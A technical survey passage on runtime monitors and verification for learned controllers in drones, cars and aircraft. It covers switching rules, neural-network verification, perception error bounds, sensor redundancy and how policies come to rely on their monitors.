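Bayesian fault injection, a method designed for self-driving cars, uses a learned model to predict which failures will be dangerous. Taylor and colleagues wrote their own version, which took about ten seconds to assess each case, so it covered less than one second of flight in the time allowed. The comparison with 70 is therefore fairer than the one with 2. Their version also found four of the ten new bugs. It did worst during take-off and landing, where its model had little data.

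### Flaws without a failed sensor

Override logic can also go wrong when every sensor works. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for such flaws in the same two autopilots. One model reads the code that handles each command and suggests possible flaws. Another writes a test for each suggestion and runs it in a simulator, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour. The log check is needed because many of these flaws do not cause a crash, so a general check like Avis's could miss them.

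The system suggested 428 flaws, of which 235 needed hardware that the simulator lacked. It tested the rest and reported 147. Two experts rejected 40 of those and merged two duplicate pairs, leaving 105 confirmed flaws. More than half concerned the handling of inputs, such as code that accepted NaN as the radius of a circular flight boundary. Eight were failures to enforce a safeguard.

One PX4 flaw causes repeated switching. If a drone enters a no-fly zone, the autopilot flies it back out. In a narrow corridor between two zones, this manoeuvre can carry the drone into the other zone, which triggers the same response in the opposite direction. The drone can then go back and forth until an operator takes over. Each manoeuvre is correct for the zone that triggered it, so a test with a single zone would not reveal the problem.

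PX4's fallback destination can also be dangerous. An operator can change the drone's home position during a flight, and the autopilot does not reliably check the new position against the no-fly zones. A later return-to-home command can therefore take the drone into one.

In a third case, the operator orders the drone to pause. One module switches the mode to "hold", but because of a timing error another module may keep the old waypoint, so the drone keeps flying. A monitor that uses such a command as its fallback should check that the vehicle is slowing down, since the display would show "hold" even if the drone had not stopped.

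### Comparing switching rules

Engineers can compare candidate switching rules by running them all in the same simulated scenarios. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool for this, which records how often the system switches, how long each controller is in charge, how close the vehicle comes to danger and how long each decision takes.

They compared two rules. The first simulates one future trajectory and switches to the fallback if that trajectory becomes unsafe. The second computes all the trajectories the vehicle could follow and switches if any of them is unsafe. The second takes more into account but needs more time:

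| Scenario | One trajectory (ms per decision) | All trajectories (ms per decision) |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another | 0.07 | 1.71 |
| One aircraft avoiding the ground | 6.08 | 47.65 |
| Ten aircraft avoiding each other and a building | 49.77 | 114.08 |

The simulation advanced in steps of 50 ms. With ten aircraft, the more thorough rule would have taken more than twice that long, so on a real aircraft its decisions would arrive late unless the code or hardware were faster. The published comparison covers only computing time, so it does not show which rule kept the vehicles safer.

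### Flight tests

A simulator contains some of the engineers' assumptions about the vehicle, so the last step is to test the real one. Hobbs and colleagues planned to limit the risk by starting with a simulated lead aircraft. The real aircraft would receive the simulated one's position as if it were flying nearby, so a mistake by the network or the monitor could not cause a collision. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time, and a separate system would switch off the experimental controller if the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions.

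Boeing and Collins Aerospace have flown a learned collision-avoidance system with a monitor. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, describe the network, which Boeing demonstrated on a Cessna Caravan in Washington state in 2021. They trained it on a simplified two-dimensional model of two aircraft. When they connected its commands directly to the aircraft's controller, the differences between the model and the aircraft caused oscillations. They therefore used the network to plan a route of 20 waypoints, which the existing controller could follow while correcting for those differences. The system needed less than 60 ms to produce a route covering 400 seconds.

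In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues still considered the failure rate too high for the network to operate without a monitor. The simulations were fairly easy, since the other aircraft never changed course and the network knew its position exactly.

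Cofer describes the monitor, which Collins built. When an alert warns of a conflict, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The monitor predicts where each route would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft will go, then selects a route. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and an encounter in which the monitor had to request a new route because the first did not extend far enough ahead. In another scenario, the team deliberately installed a defective network. This tests the switch to the backup more directly, because the normal network would seldom propose a route that the monitor had to reject.

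## Carrying the analysis through the neural network

The arbitrary-output assumption lets engineers prove a monitor correct without looking inside the policy, but it is too coarse when the property depends on what the policy does. For example, nobody can prove that a vehicle reaches its destination if its policy may output anything, because the policy might never move the vehicle. A learned fallback causes a similar problem, since it is supposed to be the trusted part but can fail, as the F-16 networks did. A shield that assumes worst-case outputs from a good policy also wastes computing time and may override harmless commands.

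In these cases, the analysis has to cover the network's own calculations. The result then holds for only one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat the analysis whenever they retrain the network.

### Why the paths are too many

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. To a symbolic execution engine, this is an if-statement. Take a policy with two such units that turns the gap $g$ to an obstacle, in metres, into an acceleration $a$:

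$$h_1 = \max(0,\ g - 65), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ g - 72), \qquad a = -5 + h_1 - h_2 .$$

The policy brakes at 5 m/s² if the gap is at most 65 m and accelerates at 2 m/s² if the gap is at least 72 m. In between, the command rises steadily from −5 to 2.

Two units that can each be on or off have four combinations, called activation patterns. One is impossible here, because a gap above 72 m is also above 65 m. An engine could check the other three as easily as the four paths of the braking monitor.

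With 300 units, there are up to $2^{300}$ patterns, although many may be impossible. If all 300 units are in one layer and the only inputs are gap and speed, each unit switches along a straight line in the plane, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions. An engine could work through that many. But with 14 inputs the maximum is above $10^{23}$, and further layers can divide the regions again.

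### Concolic testing of networks

A single activation pattern is easy to analyse because the network is a linear function once every unit is fixed as on or off. A linear program can then find an input that produces the pattern. Sun, Wu and colleagues used this to build the first concolic tester for neural networks (*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, 2018).

The tester starts by running the network on a single image. From the units that no test has switched on yet, it picks the one that came closest to switching on. It then searches for the nearest image that switches this unit on while leaving every unit in the earlier layers as it was. It adds this image to the tests and repeats the process.

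On a network that reads handwritten digits, the concolic tester's inputs switched on 97.6% of the units, compared with 81% to 83% for the earlier tool DeepXplore. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while the concolic tester had a limit of 12 hours. High neuron coverage is poor evidence of safety, so the misclassified images are more useful. About 14% of the tests that the concolic tester generated for neuron coverage on this network were close to a known image but received a different label. In some of them, no pixel differed from the known image by more than one step out of 255.

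Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to test this way because they use exponentials, which SMT solvers do not support directly, and because their usual implementations hide individual calculations inside libraries. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the attention calculation in plain Python so that an engine can follow each comparison. The engine replaces the argument of every exponential with its current concrete value. It also estimates how strongly each unit influences the network's answer and tries the branches linked to influential units first.

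The experiments covered five image classifiers, three of them small transformers with at most 400,000 parameters, with 100 images each. The tester could change only one of the 3,072 numbers in an image. Within 15 minutes per image, it changed the classifier's answer in 300 of the 500 cases, compared with 75 for a search that used only the network's outputs. On one transformer, random values for the same number in the image succeeded in only 1% to 5% of attempts, so most of the success came from the solver. Ordering the branches by influence halved the median time per attack but raised the success rate only from 56% to 60%.

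Both testers run the original network on each new input, so any change of answer they report is real. If a search finds no change, one may still exist, because Sun and colleagues' tool covers only selected patterns and Hong and colleagues' tool can miss inputs by approximating the exponentials. Whether a changed answer leads to a crash depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

### Bounding the output

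A proof has to cover all patterns at once. One way is to over-approximate the network, which means computing a set that contains every output it can produce. The simplest version is interval arithmetic, the same technique that bounds rounding errors. For the two-unit policy it gives:

| Gap (m) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Computed bounds on $a$ | True range of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 65 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
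| 65 to 80 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 8 | −13 to 10 | −5 to 2 |
| 65 to 72 | 0 to 7 | 0 | −5 to 2 | −5 to 2 |
| 72 to 80 | 7 to 15 | 0 to 8 | −6 to 10 | 2 |

The bounds in the first row prove that the policy brakes fully at every gap from 50 to 65 m. Those in the second row are correct but much too wide, because interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, although both depend on the same gap. It allows $h_1 = 0$ together with $h_2 = 8$, which no gap can produce.

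Splitting the range at 72 m gives exact bounds for the lower half but leaves those for the upper half too wide. Keeping the formulas for $h_1$ and $h_2$ as well as their numeric bounds fixes the upper half. Above 72 m, $h_1 = g - 65$ and $h_2 = g - 72$, so their difference is always 7 and the command is always 2. Network analysers such as DeepSymbol and ERAN track such linear relations. They still lose some precision on large networks, so a failed proof may result from loose bounds rather than a fault in the network.

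### Analysing the program and the network together

Bounds on a network's output are most useful when they account for the inputs it can receive, which depend on the program around it. In a vehicle, for example, the network's command changes the speed, which is one of the network's next inputs. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) therefore connects two existing analysers, one for the program and one for the network. The program analyser works through the code with sets of possible values. When it reaches a call to the network, it passes the set of possible inputs to the network analyser and continues with the set of outputs it gets back.

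The analysis was tested on 26 variants of Racetrack, a benchmark in which a vehicle must cross a grid to a goal without hitting an obstacle. The program has about 400 lines of C, and the network has 14 inputs, 64 units in each hidden layer and nine possible accelerations as outputs. Random disturbances could cancel the network's command when the vehicle was more than three cells from an obstacle. The analysis covered up to 50 moves.

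With the arbitrary-output assumption, the program analyser could not prove the vehicle safe from any starting cell. With well-trained networks, the two analysers together proved that the vehicle always reaches the goal from most starting cells. On the smallest map, they proved this for 216 of the 233 cells. The comparison shows how much the assumption weakens the analysis when a program has no monitor that overrides every dangerous command. A proved shield could have prevented the crashes, but it could not have guaranteed that the vehicle reached the goal.

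The two analysers have to exchange sets without losing too much detail. Suppose the network can choose only acceleration 1 or 7. If the program analyser can store only one interval, it has to include every value from 1 to 7, and one of the extra values may lead to a crash. Christakis and colleagues therefore chose a representation that can store several separate intervals.

The analysis proved fewer cells with poorer networks, and also when the network could choose any acceleration to which it gave a confidence above 25%. The latter change reduced the number of proved cells on the second map from 455 to 109. The analysis is also limited by its running time, which was about 8 to 19 minutes per starting cell with DeepSymbol and well-trained networks.

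A mismatch between the program's units and the network's can also invalidate a proof. The Racetrack program stores positions as integers, while the network expects scaled decimal numbers, so a property proved for an input of 0.65 applies to the program only if 0.65 stands for 65 m. In Vehicle, a specification language for programs that contain networks, an engineer writes a property in the program's units, and the compiler translates it into queries about the network's scaled inputs. If a network verifier proves them, the compiler exports the property to a theorem prover as an established fact that the engineer can use in a proof about the whole program. The theorem prover does not examine the network's weights, so the final result also depends on the network verifier and the translation being correct.

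### Checking a network against a proved envelope

The Racetrack proofs stop after 50 moves, whereas the proofs of switching rules cover trips of any length. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), carry that advantage over to networks with a method called VerSAILLE. They start from a control envelope, a proved model that permits a range of commands in each state. Instead of evaluating the envelope's ModelPlex formula during the drive, VerSAILLE asks a network verifier whether the network could ever violate it:

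$$\text{state satisfies the invariant} \ \wedge\ \text{network's command is not permitted}.$$

If no state makes this true, the network always stays within the envelope, and the envelope's safety proof applies to the network for a trip of any length. The verifier only has to consider one decision at a time, because the invariant covers the rest of the trip.

The envelope for the braking vehicle requires full braking below the switching threshold and allows any command from −5 to 2 m/s² above it. At 20 m/s, the two-unit policy satisfies the envelope because it brakes fully at distances up to 65 m and the threshold is 64.35 m. However, the policy ignores speed. At 25 m/s and 73 m from the obstacle, the vehicle could still stop in time, since the stopping condition requires 72.5 m, but the policy accelerates at 2 m/s². Half a second later, the vehicle is 60.25 m away and moving at 26 m/s. The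 policy now brakes fully, but the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 8.6 m/s. A verifier would return the state at 25 m/s and 73 m as a counterexample.

Some counterexamples do not lead to a crash. At 21 m/s and 67 m, the policy brakes at 3 m/s², which violates the envelope because the threshold is 69.15 m. The vehicle could still stop in time after half a second of this gentler braking, so a more permissive envelope that accounts for the command would accept it.

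The formula contains the square of the speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote NCubeV, a tool that approximates the curved boundaries with straight ones and passes the resulting queries to an ordinary verifier. It then checks each possible counterexample against the exact formula, so a crude approximation slows the verification but does not affect the answer. On a benchmark for avoiding vertical collisions between aircraft, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and listed all the unsafe regions in others.

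In their 2025 highway study, Prebet and colleagues also used NCubeV to map all the states in which two trained networks violated the proved envelope. They found many counterexamples even after trying to correct the mismatch between the specification and the simulator, and they take this as a sign of further problems in the training environment. They add that such a map can reveal faults that never appear in simulation.

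### Shielding only where the network may be unsafe

If a verifier finds that a network is unsafe in some regions, engineers can still use it without a shield everywhere else. Corsi and colleagues do this for two simulated navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent crosses a two-dimensional area with obstacles. In Mapless Navigation, a robot uses local sensors to find its way through an unknown space.

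An ordinary shield overrode only 5% to 11% of the actions in Particle World, but it had to check all of them. To avoid most of these checks, the method has five steps:

1. A program divides the possible inputs into regions and tests random inputs from each. It provisionally labels a region safe if none of them leads to an unsafe action. Otherwise it labels the region unsafe or splits it further.
2. The network verifier Marabou tries to prove that each provisionally safe region really is safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region becomes unsafe.
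3. Another program merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones. Particle World had about 60,000 on average, too many to search quickly in every control cycle. Merging may include some safe inputs, but this only activates the shield more often than necessary.
4. A solver simplifies the description of the unsafe regions.
5. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input is in an unsafe region.

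The table compares the time needed to run a policy with a shield to the time without one, for five policies per task:

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Shield always on | 31 to 40 times as long | 4.4 to 4.8 times as long |
| Shield on only in unsafe regions | 13 to 21.5 times as long | 1.5 to 3.6 times as long |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |

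The absolute overhead is high partly because each shield enforced 1,000 formulas. The timed versions left out the fourth step because the simplified description was slightly slower to check than the list of regions.

For Particle World, the proofs in the second step took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. Corsi and colleagues skipped these proofs for Mapless Navigation to save time, so the lower overheads there come with only a probabilistic guarantee.

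A policy that was safe everywhere would need no shield, but Corsi and colleagues report finding none among the hundreds they analysed. They publish individual results only for the five best policies in Particle World. The verifier considers every input in the domain, including some that a robot may never encounter. A policy that fails this test could still be safe from every realistic starting point, but the test cannot show that.

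### Repairing the controller

Engineers can also use a failed proof to correct the controller. Changing the last command before a crash may not help, because the mistake can come much earlier. By the time the two-unit policy starts braking, at 60.25 m and 26 m/s, no command can prevent the crash, so the policy has to change what it does at 73 m.

Retraining may correct that decision but spoil others. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, instead change only individual decisions. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the plant's states into finitely many cells and give one command for each cell. They used a type of network that is trained in the usual way but can be described exactly as a digital circuit. The analysis therefore has to over-approximate only the plant's motion, not the controller.

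1. Starting from a set of initial states, the program computes which states the plant could reach after each control step.
2. If some of these states could lead to a violation at the next step, it looks for other commands that would avoid one.
3. If it finds none, it goes back a step and looks for a command that keeps the plant safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it succeeds or reaches the start.
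4. A solver picks one command for each affected cell so that all the corrections work together, preferring commands close to the original ones. The program then resumes the forward analysis.

If the method succeeds, the repaired controller is safe up to the time horizon. If the set of reachable states also stops growing, the controller is safe at all later times too. If the method fails, the result is inconclusive, and a safe repair may still exist.

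In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the rule that collisions are unsafe and could correct only by full braking. When Kresse and colleagues also specified the states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour by their measure. Retraining the same type of controller with the same information changed 97%. A separate retraining method, given only the rule that collisions are unsafe, produced no controller that was safe in every test.

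The original controller in a simulated car had no violations in 1,000 random runs, but the analysis could not rule out a violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether those cells contained a rare fault or the over-approximation was too wide, in which case the repair changed harmless decisions to make the proof work.

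The method does not apply directly to an ordinary network with continuous outputs. All three test problems had few variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge. The search for corrections also takes a lot of computation when a mistake causes a violation only many steps later.

### Verifying the next few seconds

A monitor can analyse a network during the drive, starting from the current state instead of every possible one. It can read the policy's present command, so it needs bounds only on later commands. These bounds matter most if the fallback is a network, because the monitor has to predict what the fallback would do after taking over.

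Suppose the braking vehicle uses the two-unit policy as its fallback. It is travelling at 20 m/s, and the sensors place the obstacle between 59.5 and 60.5 m away. The first row of the interval table shows that the fallback brakes fully at all of these gaps. The gap only shrinks as the vehicle approaches, so the fallback keeps braking. The vehicle stops after 40 m, at least 19.5 m from the obstacle. The monitor has to look only four seconds ahead, because by then the vehicle has stopped and can no longer hit the obstacle.

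At 25 m/s and 73 m, the same check fails because the fallback would accelerate, and by then the monitor has no good fallback. The monitor must therefore check each proposed command before the vehicle carries it out and keep the last plan that passed, as in the black-box Simplex design.

Speed limits how far ahead such a check can look. The Racetrack analysis took minutes for up to 50 moves, while the braking vehicle's monitor has half a second. Christakis and colleagues also tried a check that needs much less computation, in which the program uses the network to predict one to three further moves and reverses the acceleration if it predicts a crash. With this check, the analysers could prove more starting cells safe. But the check follows only one predicted run, so by itself it can miss a crash that a disturbance would cause. It also slowed the advance analysis, raising the average time per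 starting cell from 28 minutes to 1 hour 47 minutes when the program predicted three further moves.

Checking a barrier certificate at run time requires less computation because the monitor only evaluates a function, such as the braking vehicle's margin $g - D - v^2/(2B)$, for the predicted next state. With conventional braking, a state with a non-negative margin always has a safe next command. With a learned fallback, a successful check covers only the next step, and the fallback could still fail the check at the following step. Ruling this out requires a proof about the network in advance. Teuber and colleagues noted in 2024 that, for continuous-time systems, verification of learned certificates had not scaled beyond simple linear control functions.

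## When the monitor's inputs come from learned components

So far, the braking monitor has read the gap to the obstacle from a range finder. Many vehicles instead find obstacles with a camera and a neural network, which outputs a distance or a list of objects. The proof of the switching rule then covers the real vehicle only if the network's output is right. Suppose the network reports a gap of 70 m at 20 m/s when the obstacle is 50 m away. The monitor correctly applies its 64.35 m threshold and lets the policy accelerate, and half a second later the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

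The arbitrary-output assumption does not help here, because nothing checks the reported gap the way the monitor checks the policy's commands. If the network could report any value, no threshold would be safe. Engineers cannot check every image either. There are about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones showing an obstacle 50 m away.

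### A bounded error widens the threshold

The problem is manageable if the error has a known limit. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors whose readings differ from the true value by at most $\Delta$. The controller may choose a command only if it is safe for every true value within $\Delta$ of the reading.

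For the braking vehicle, the worst case is the smallest possible gap and the highest possible speed. If the reported gap $\hat g$ can be wrong by 2 m, the monitor must compare $\hat g - 2$ with the threshold, so at 20 m/s it needs a reading of 66.35 m. If the speed can also be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the monitor must use the threshold for 20.5 m/s, which raises the required reading to 68.7 m. The earlier proof then applies unchanged, because whenever the monitor accepts a reading, the true gap and speed satisfy the original switching condition.

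Sensor error also makes it harder to check whether the plant still follows the model. The monitor no longer has access to the true state, so it can only test whether the model allows some pair of values, each within $\Delta$ of the corresponding one of the last two readings. A slow drift can pass this test at every step. Mitsch and Platzer show that after $n$ steps the true value may differ from the model's prediction by up to $2\Delta(n+1)$, which is 44 m for $\Delta = 2$ m and ten steps.

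A monitor that stores earlier readings detects the drift sooner. In their example, one aircraft measures the speed of another and assumes that it is constant. Suppose the readings are 100.4, 99.8 and 99.2 m/s, each with an error of at most 0.5 m/s. Neighbouring readings differ by only 0.6 m/s, so each pair is consistent with a constant speed. But the first reading implies a speed of at least 99.9 m/s, and the third implies at most 99.7 m/s. A monitor that tracks the range of speeds compatible with all the readings detects this contradiction. If the readings are consistent, the range usually narrows, so the monitor can use a smaller margin.

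These guarantees assume that the sensor never exceeds its error limit. Mitsch and Platzer leave fault detection and outlier correction to sensor fusion, which compares readings from several sensors.

### A missed obstacle has no useful bound

When a network misses an obstacle, its output shows a clear road, so the error in the distance can be large. Suppose the software then sets the gap to 100 m, the limit of the camera's range, when the obstacle is 30 m away, an error of 70 m. Since the obstacle could be anywhere within range, a margin that covers every miss has to be 100 m. The monitor would then subtract 100 m from every reading, and the vehicle could never set off.

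A better algorithm in the monitor cannot solve this if the information is missing from its input. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for any two situations that require different decisions, such as an empty road and a road with a pedestrian:

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the monitor permits an unsafe action, $\beta$ is the probability that it rejects a safe one, and $\delta$ measures how well the observations distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing leaves no trace in a night-time image, so $\delta = 0$. A monitor that lets the vehicle continue on 99% of empty roads must then also let it continue towards at least 99% of such pedestrians. If adding radar raised $\delta$ to 0.9, the theorem would allow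 $\alpha + \beta$ to be as low as 0.1.

### Contracts on what the network reports

A perception contract states how far the network's output may differ from the truth under given conditions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as an over-approximation of the perception software that holds in at least part of the environment. Engineers can then prove that the vehicle is safe for every output the contract allows, without reasoning about individual pixels.

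For example, a contract might state that in daylight on a dry road, the reported gap exceeds the true one by at most 5% plus 1 m. At 20 m/s the true gap must be at least 64.35 m, so the monitor must require a reading of at least $1.05 \times 64.35 + 1 \approx 68.6$ m. Unlike a fixed $\Delta$, this margin can grow with distance, which suits cameras because a distant object covers only a few pixels.

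Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and for landing aircraft by camera, the subject of *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023). They can use a contract to prove that a car stays in its lane, but they cannot prove that the real network satisfies the contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, the perception software is too complex for that, so engineers check conformance on recorded inputs and outputs. A missed obstacle violates the example contract, so the safety proof does not cover what happens afterward.

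*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the fixed bound with a Markov model whose error probabilities are intervals, similar to those in the robust shields. The resulting guarantee covers both the model's safety and how well the model fits the environment where the vehicle will operate.

A monitor can also check contracts during the drive. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report its level of certainty, and to report "unknown" when the conditions of its contract no longer hold. The braking monitor could treat "unknown" like a NaN reading and brake. In a position paper, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose giving each assumption in the safety proof its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption still holds. Such monitors can detect fog or a dirty lens, but they are less useful when the network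 misses an obstacle with high confidence in an ordinary, clear image.

### Describing the image inside the network

The network analyses in the previous section need a formula for the set of inputs. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from a camera image. The goal was to prove that the network never steers far left when the road bends right, but "the road bends right" is practically impossible to write as a condition on pixels.

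One approach is to train a small second network, the characteriser, to recognise right-hand bends. Its inputs are the values of neurons close to the main network's output, where a few numbers summarise the image. A verifier then looks for neuron values for which the characteriser detects a right-hand bend but the main network steers left. The verifier has to analyse only the last layers, not the millions of neurons before them.

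The verifier also needs limits on those neuron values. Limits derived from all possible images are too loose, and the counterexamples include images without any texture, which no camera on a road would record. Cheng and colleagues therefore used the smallest and largest values each neuron reached on the training images as the limits. A monitor in the car checks whether the neurons stay within these limits and, if one does not, warns that the proof no longer applies.

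With this method, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault.

The characteriser can also make mistakes. If a fraction $\gamma$ of images show a right-hand bend that it fails to recognise, the proof does not cover those images, so the guarantee holds only with probability $1-\gamma$. For obstacle detection, $\gamma$ would again be the rate of missed obstacles. Some properties also cannot be detected at this depth. A characteriser trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than random guessing, likely because the main network had discarded this information, which it did not need to choose a waypoint.

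### Guarantees from error rates and delays

If the network sometimes breaks its contract, engineers can estimate how often and carry the risk through the safety argument. For a monitor that makes $N$ checks, Wan and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_N + \eta,$$

where $\alpha_t$ bounds the risk that check $t$ permits something unsafe, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the design, such as a fallback that fails. The bound holds for any policy, even one that engineers replace in the middle of a drive.

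The braking monitor makes 7,200 checks an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million risk, together they contribute a risk of up to 0.72% per hour. To keep their contribution below $10^{-9}$ per hour, the risk per check would have to be below about $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$.

The risk has to cover every command the monitor would accept at that moment, because a policy may try several. Suppose a statistical check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands, with independent errors. If the policy proposes ten unsafe commands, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. Wan and colleagues therefore require the monitor to fix the set of permitted commands before it sees a proposal, and $\alpha_t$ is the risk that this set contains any unsafe command. A proved, deterministic switching rule adds no risk, so $\alpha_t$ depends only on the estimate of the vehicle's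 state.

Detection delays matter as well as misses. A perception system often reports an obstacle only after detecting it in several images, which reduces false alarms but delays the report. If the delay adds 0.3 s to the half second between checks, the threshold at 20 m/s rises from 64.35 to 73.3 m. Reporting obstacles from a single image avoids the delay, but even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would cause about seven needless interventions an hour.

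*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a method by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor. The method requires measured rates of misses and false alarms, along with a distribution of detection delays, and uses them to derive a bound on the probability of failure over a limited time.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a network detects the obstacle in all of $n$ independent test scenes. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the tests do not rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

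$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand scenes without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. (The section on shields gave 0.37% for 1,000 tries because it used a two-sided interval.)

The same calculation applies to hours of driving. To show a rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour, a common target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation, engineers need about $3 \times 10^9$ hours without a failure. That is over 340,000 years for one vehicle, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving continuously. A single failure raises the requirement to about $4.7 \times 10^9$ hours.

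Even this assumes independent trials. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 108,000 in an hour, but if the car spends that hour behind the same lorry, the images amount to little more than one test. Suppose a network's failures depend entirely on the route, for instance because of an unusual barrier at one junction. A thousand drives on 50 routes then count as 50 trials, and the bound on the share of routes with a failure is about 6% instead of 0.3%. The routes must also be a fair sample of the ones the vehicle will use.

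Retraining is also a problem because a network with new weights may fail on scenes that the old one handled. Unless engineers can show that the new network is no worse, they have to start counting hours again from zero. If they update it every month, the fleet of 1,000 vehicles collects about 730,000 hours between updates, enough to show a failure rate of about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. Engineers therefore can't retrain the monitor's perception network as freely as they can retrain the policy.

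### Independent sensors

Using several sensors could reduce the amount of testing needed if their misses are independent. Suppose a camera, a radar and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the monitor brakes if any of them reports one. With independent misses, all three would miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases, yet about 3,000 scenes without a miss would be enough to test each sensor.

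Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analyse a design of this kind for driverless freight trains at low speed. The design has three independent modules, each with two channels, and a voter. They conclude that the rate of dangerous failures can be acceptable for specific applications, under assumptions they call "not unreasonable".

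The most important assumption is that the sensors fail independently. If one obstacle in 10,000 appears in weather that blinds all three sensors, the combined miss rate is at least one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the calculated figure. Testing cannot rule out a rare shared cause without billions of scenes, so engineers have to argue from the physics, for example that radar does not depend on daylight. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, points out that shared failures of sensing, models or timing can also undermine the fallback. For example, a vehicle that pulls over when its camera is unreliable may need the same camera to find a free space.

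If an attacker can falsify measurements, the monitor needs enough sensors to identify which are false. Al-Eryani proves the condition for a monitor that intervenes only when the state requires it, assuming no measurement noise. If the attacker controls $q$ measurement channels, the channels left after removing any $2q$ must determine the quantity that matters for safety. Suppose the attacker controls one range finder. With two range finders, one reading 40 m and the other 80 m, the monitor cannot identify the false reading. With three, the two uncompromised range finders agree, and removing any two leaves one that measures the gap.

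### The policy affects what the monitor sees

A measured error rate also depends on the policy, because the policy's commands determine where the vehicle goes. Suppose the perception network misses one obstacle in 10,000 on open roads and one in 100 when driving into low sun. If a policy meets 1% of its obstacles in low sun, the average miss rate is about 0.02%. If a new policy takes a faster westbound route in the evening and meets half its obstacles in low sun, the miss rate rises to about 0.5%, roughly 25 times as high, even though the monitor and the perception network have not changed.

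The bound by Wan and colleagues still applies when the policy changes because each $\alpha_t$ has to hold after every possible history. In this example, engineers would have to use at least the rate for low sun, even if the vehicle rarely drives in it. An average over test drives is easier to measure, but it applies only to policies that produce similar drives.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) bounds the share of perception faults its monitor can miss when operating conditions differ from the recorded drives used to set the alarm threshold. The bound is the sum of the chosen tolerance, a term that shrinks with more calibration data, and the distance between the recorded conditions and those the running system meets when a fault occurs. With a tolerance of 5%, a data term of 1% and a distance of 0.2, the monitor may miss up to 26% of faults, and more calibration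 data would reduce only the 1%.

### Policies that come to depend on the monitor

The influence runs in the other direction too, since a policy that trains behind a monitor can learn to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on simulated tasks. In one task the agent had to balance a pendulum, and in the others it had to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They then tested each agent with the monitor on and off. The table shows the average success rates for one learning algorithm, with a monitor that simulates its fallback before accepting a command:

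| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

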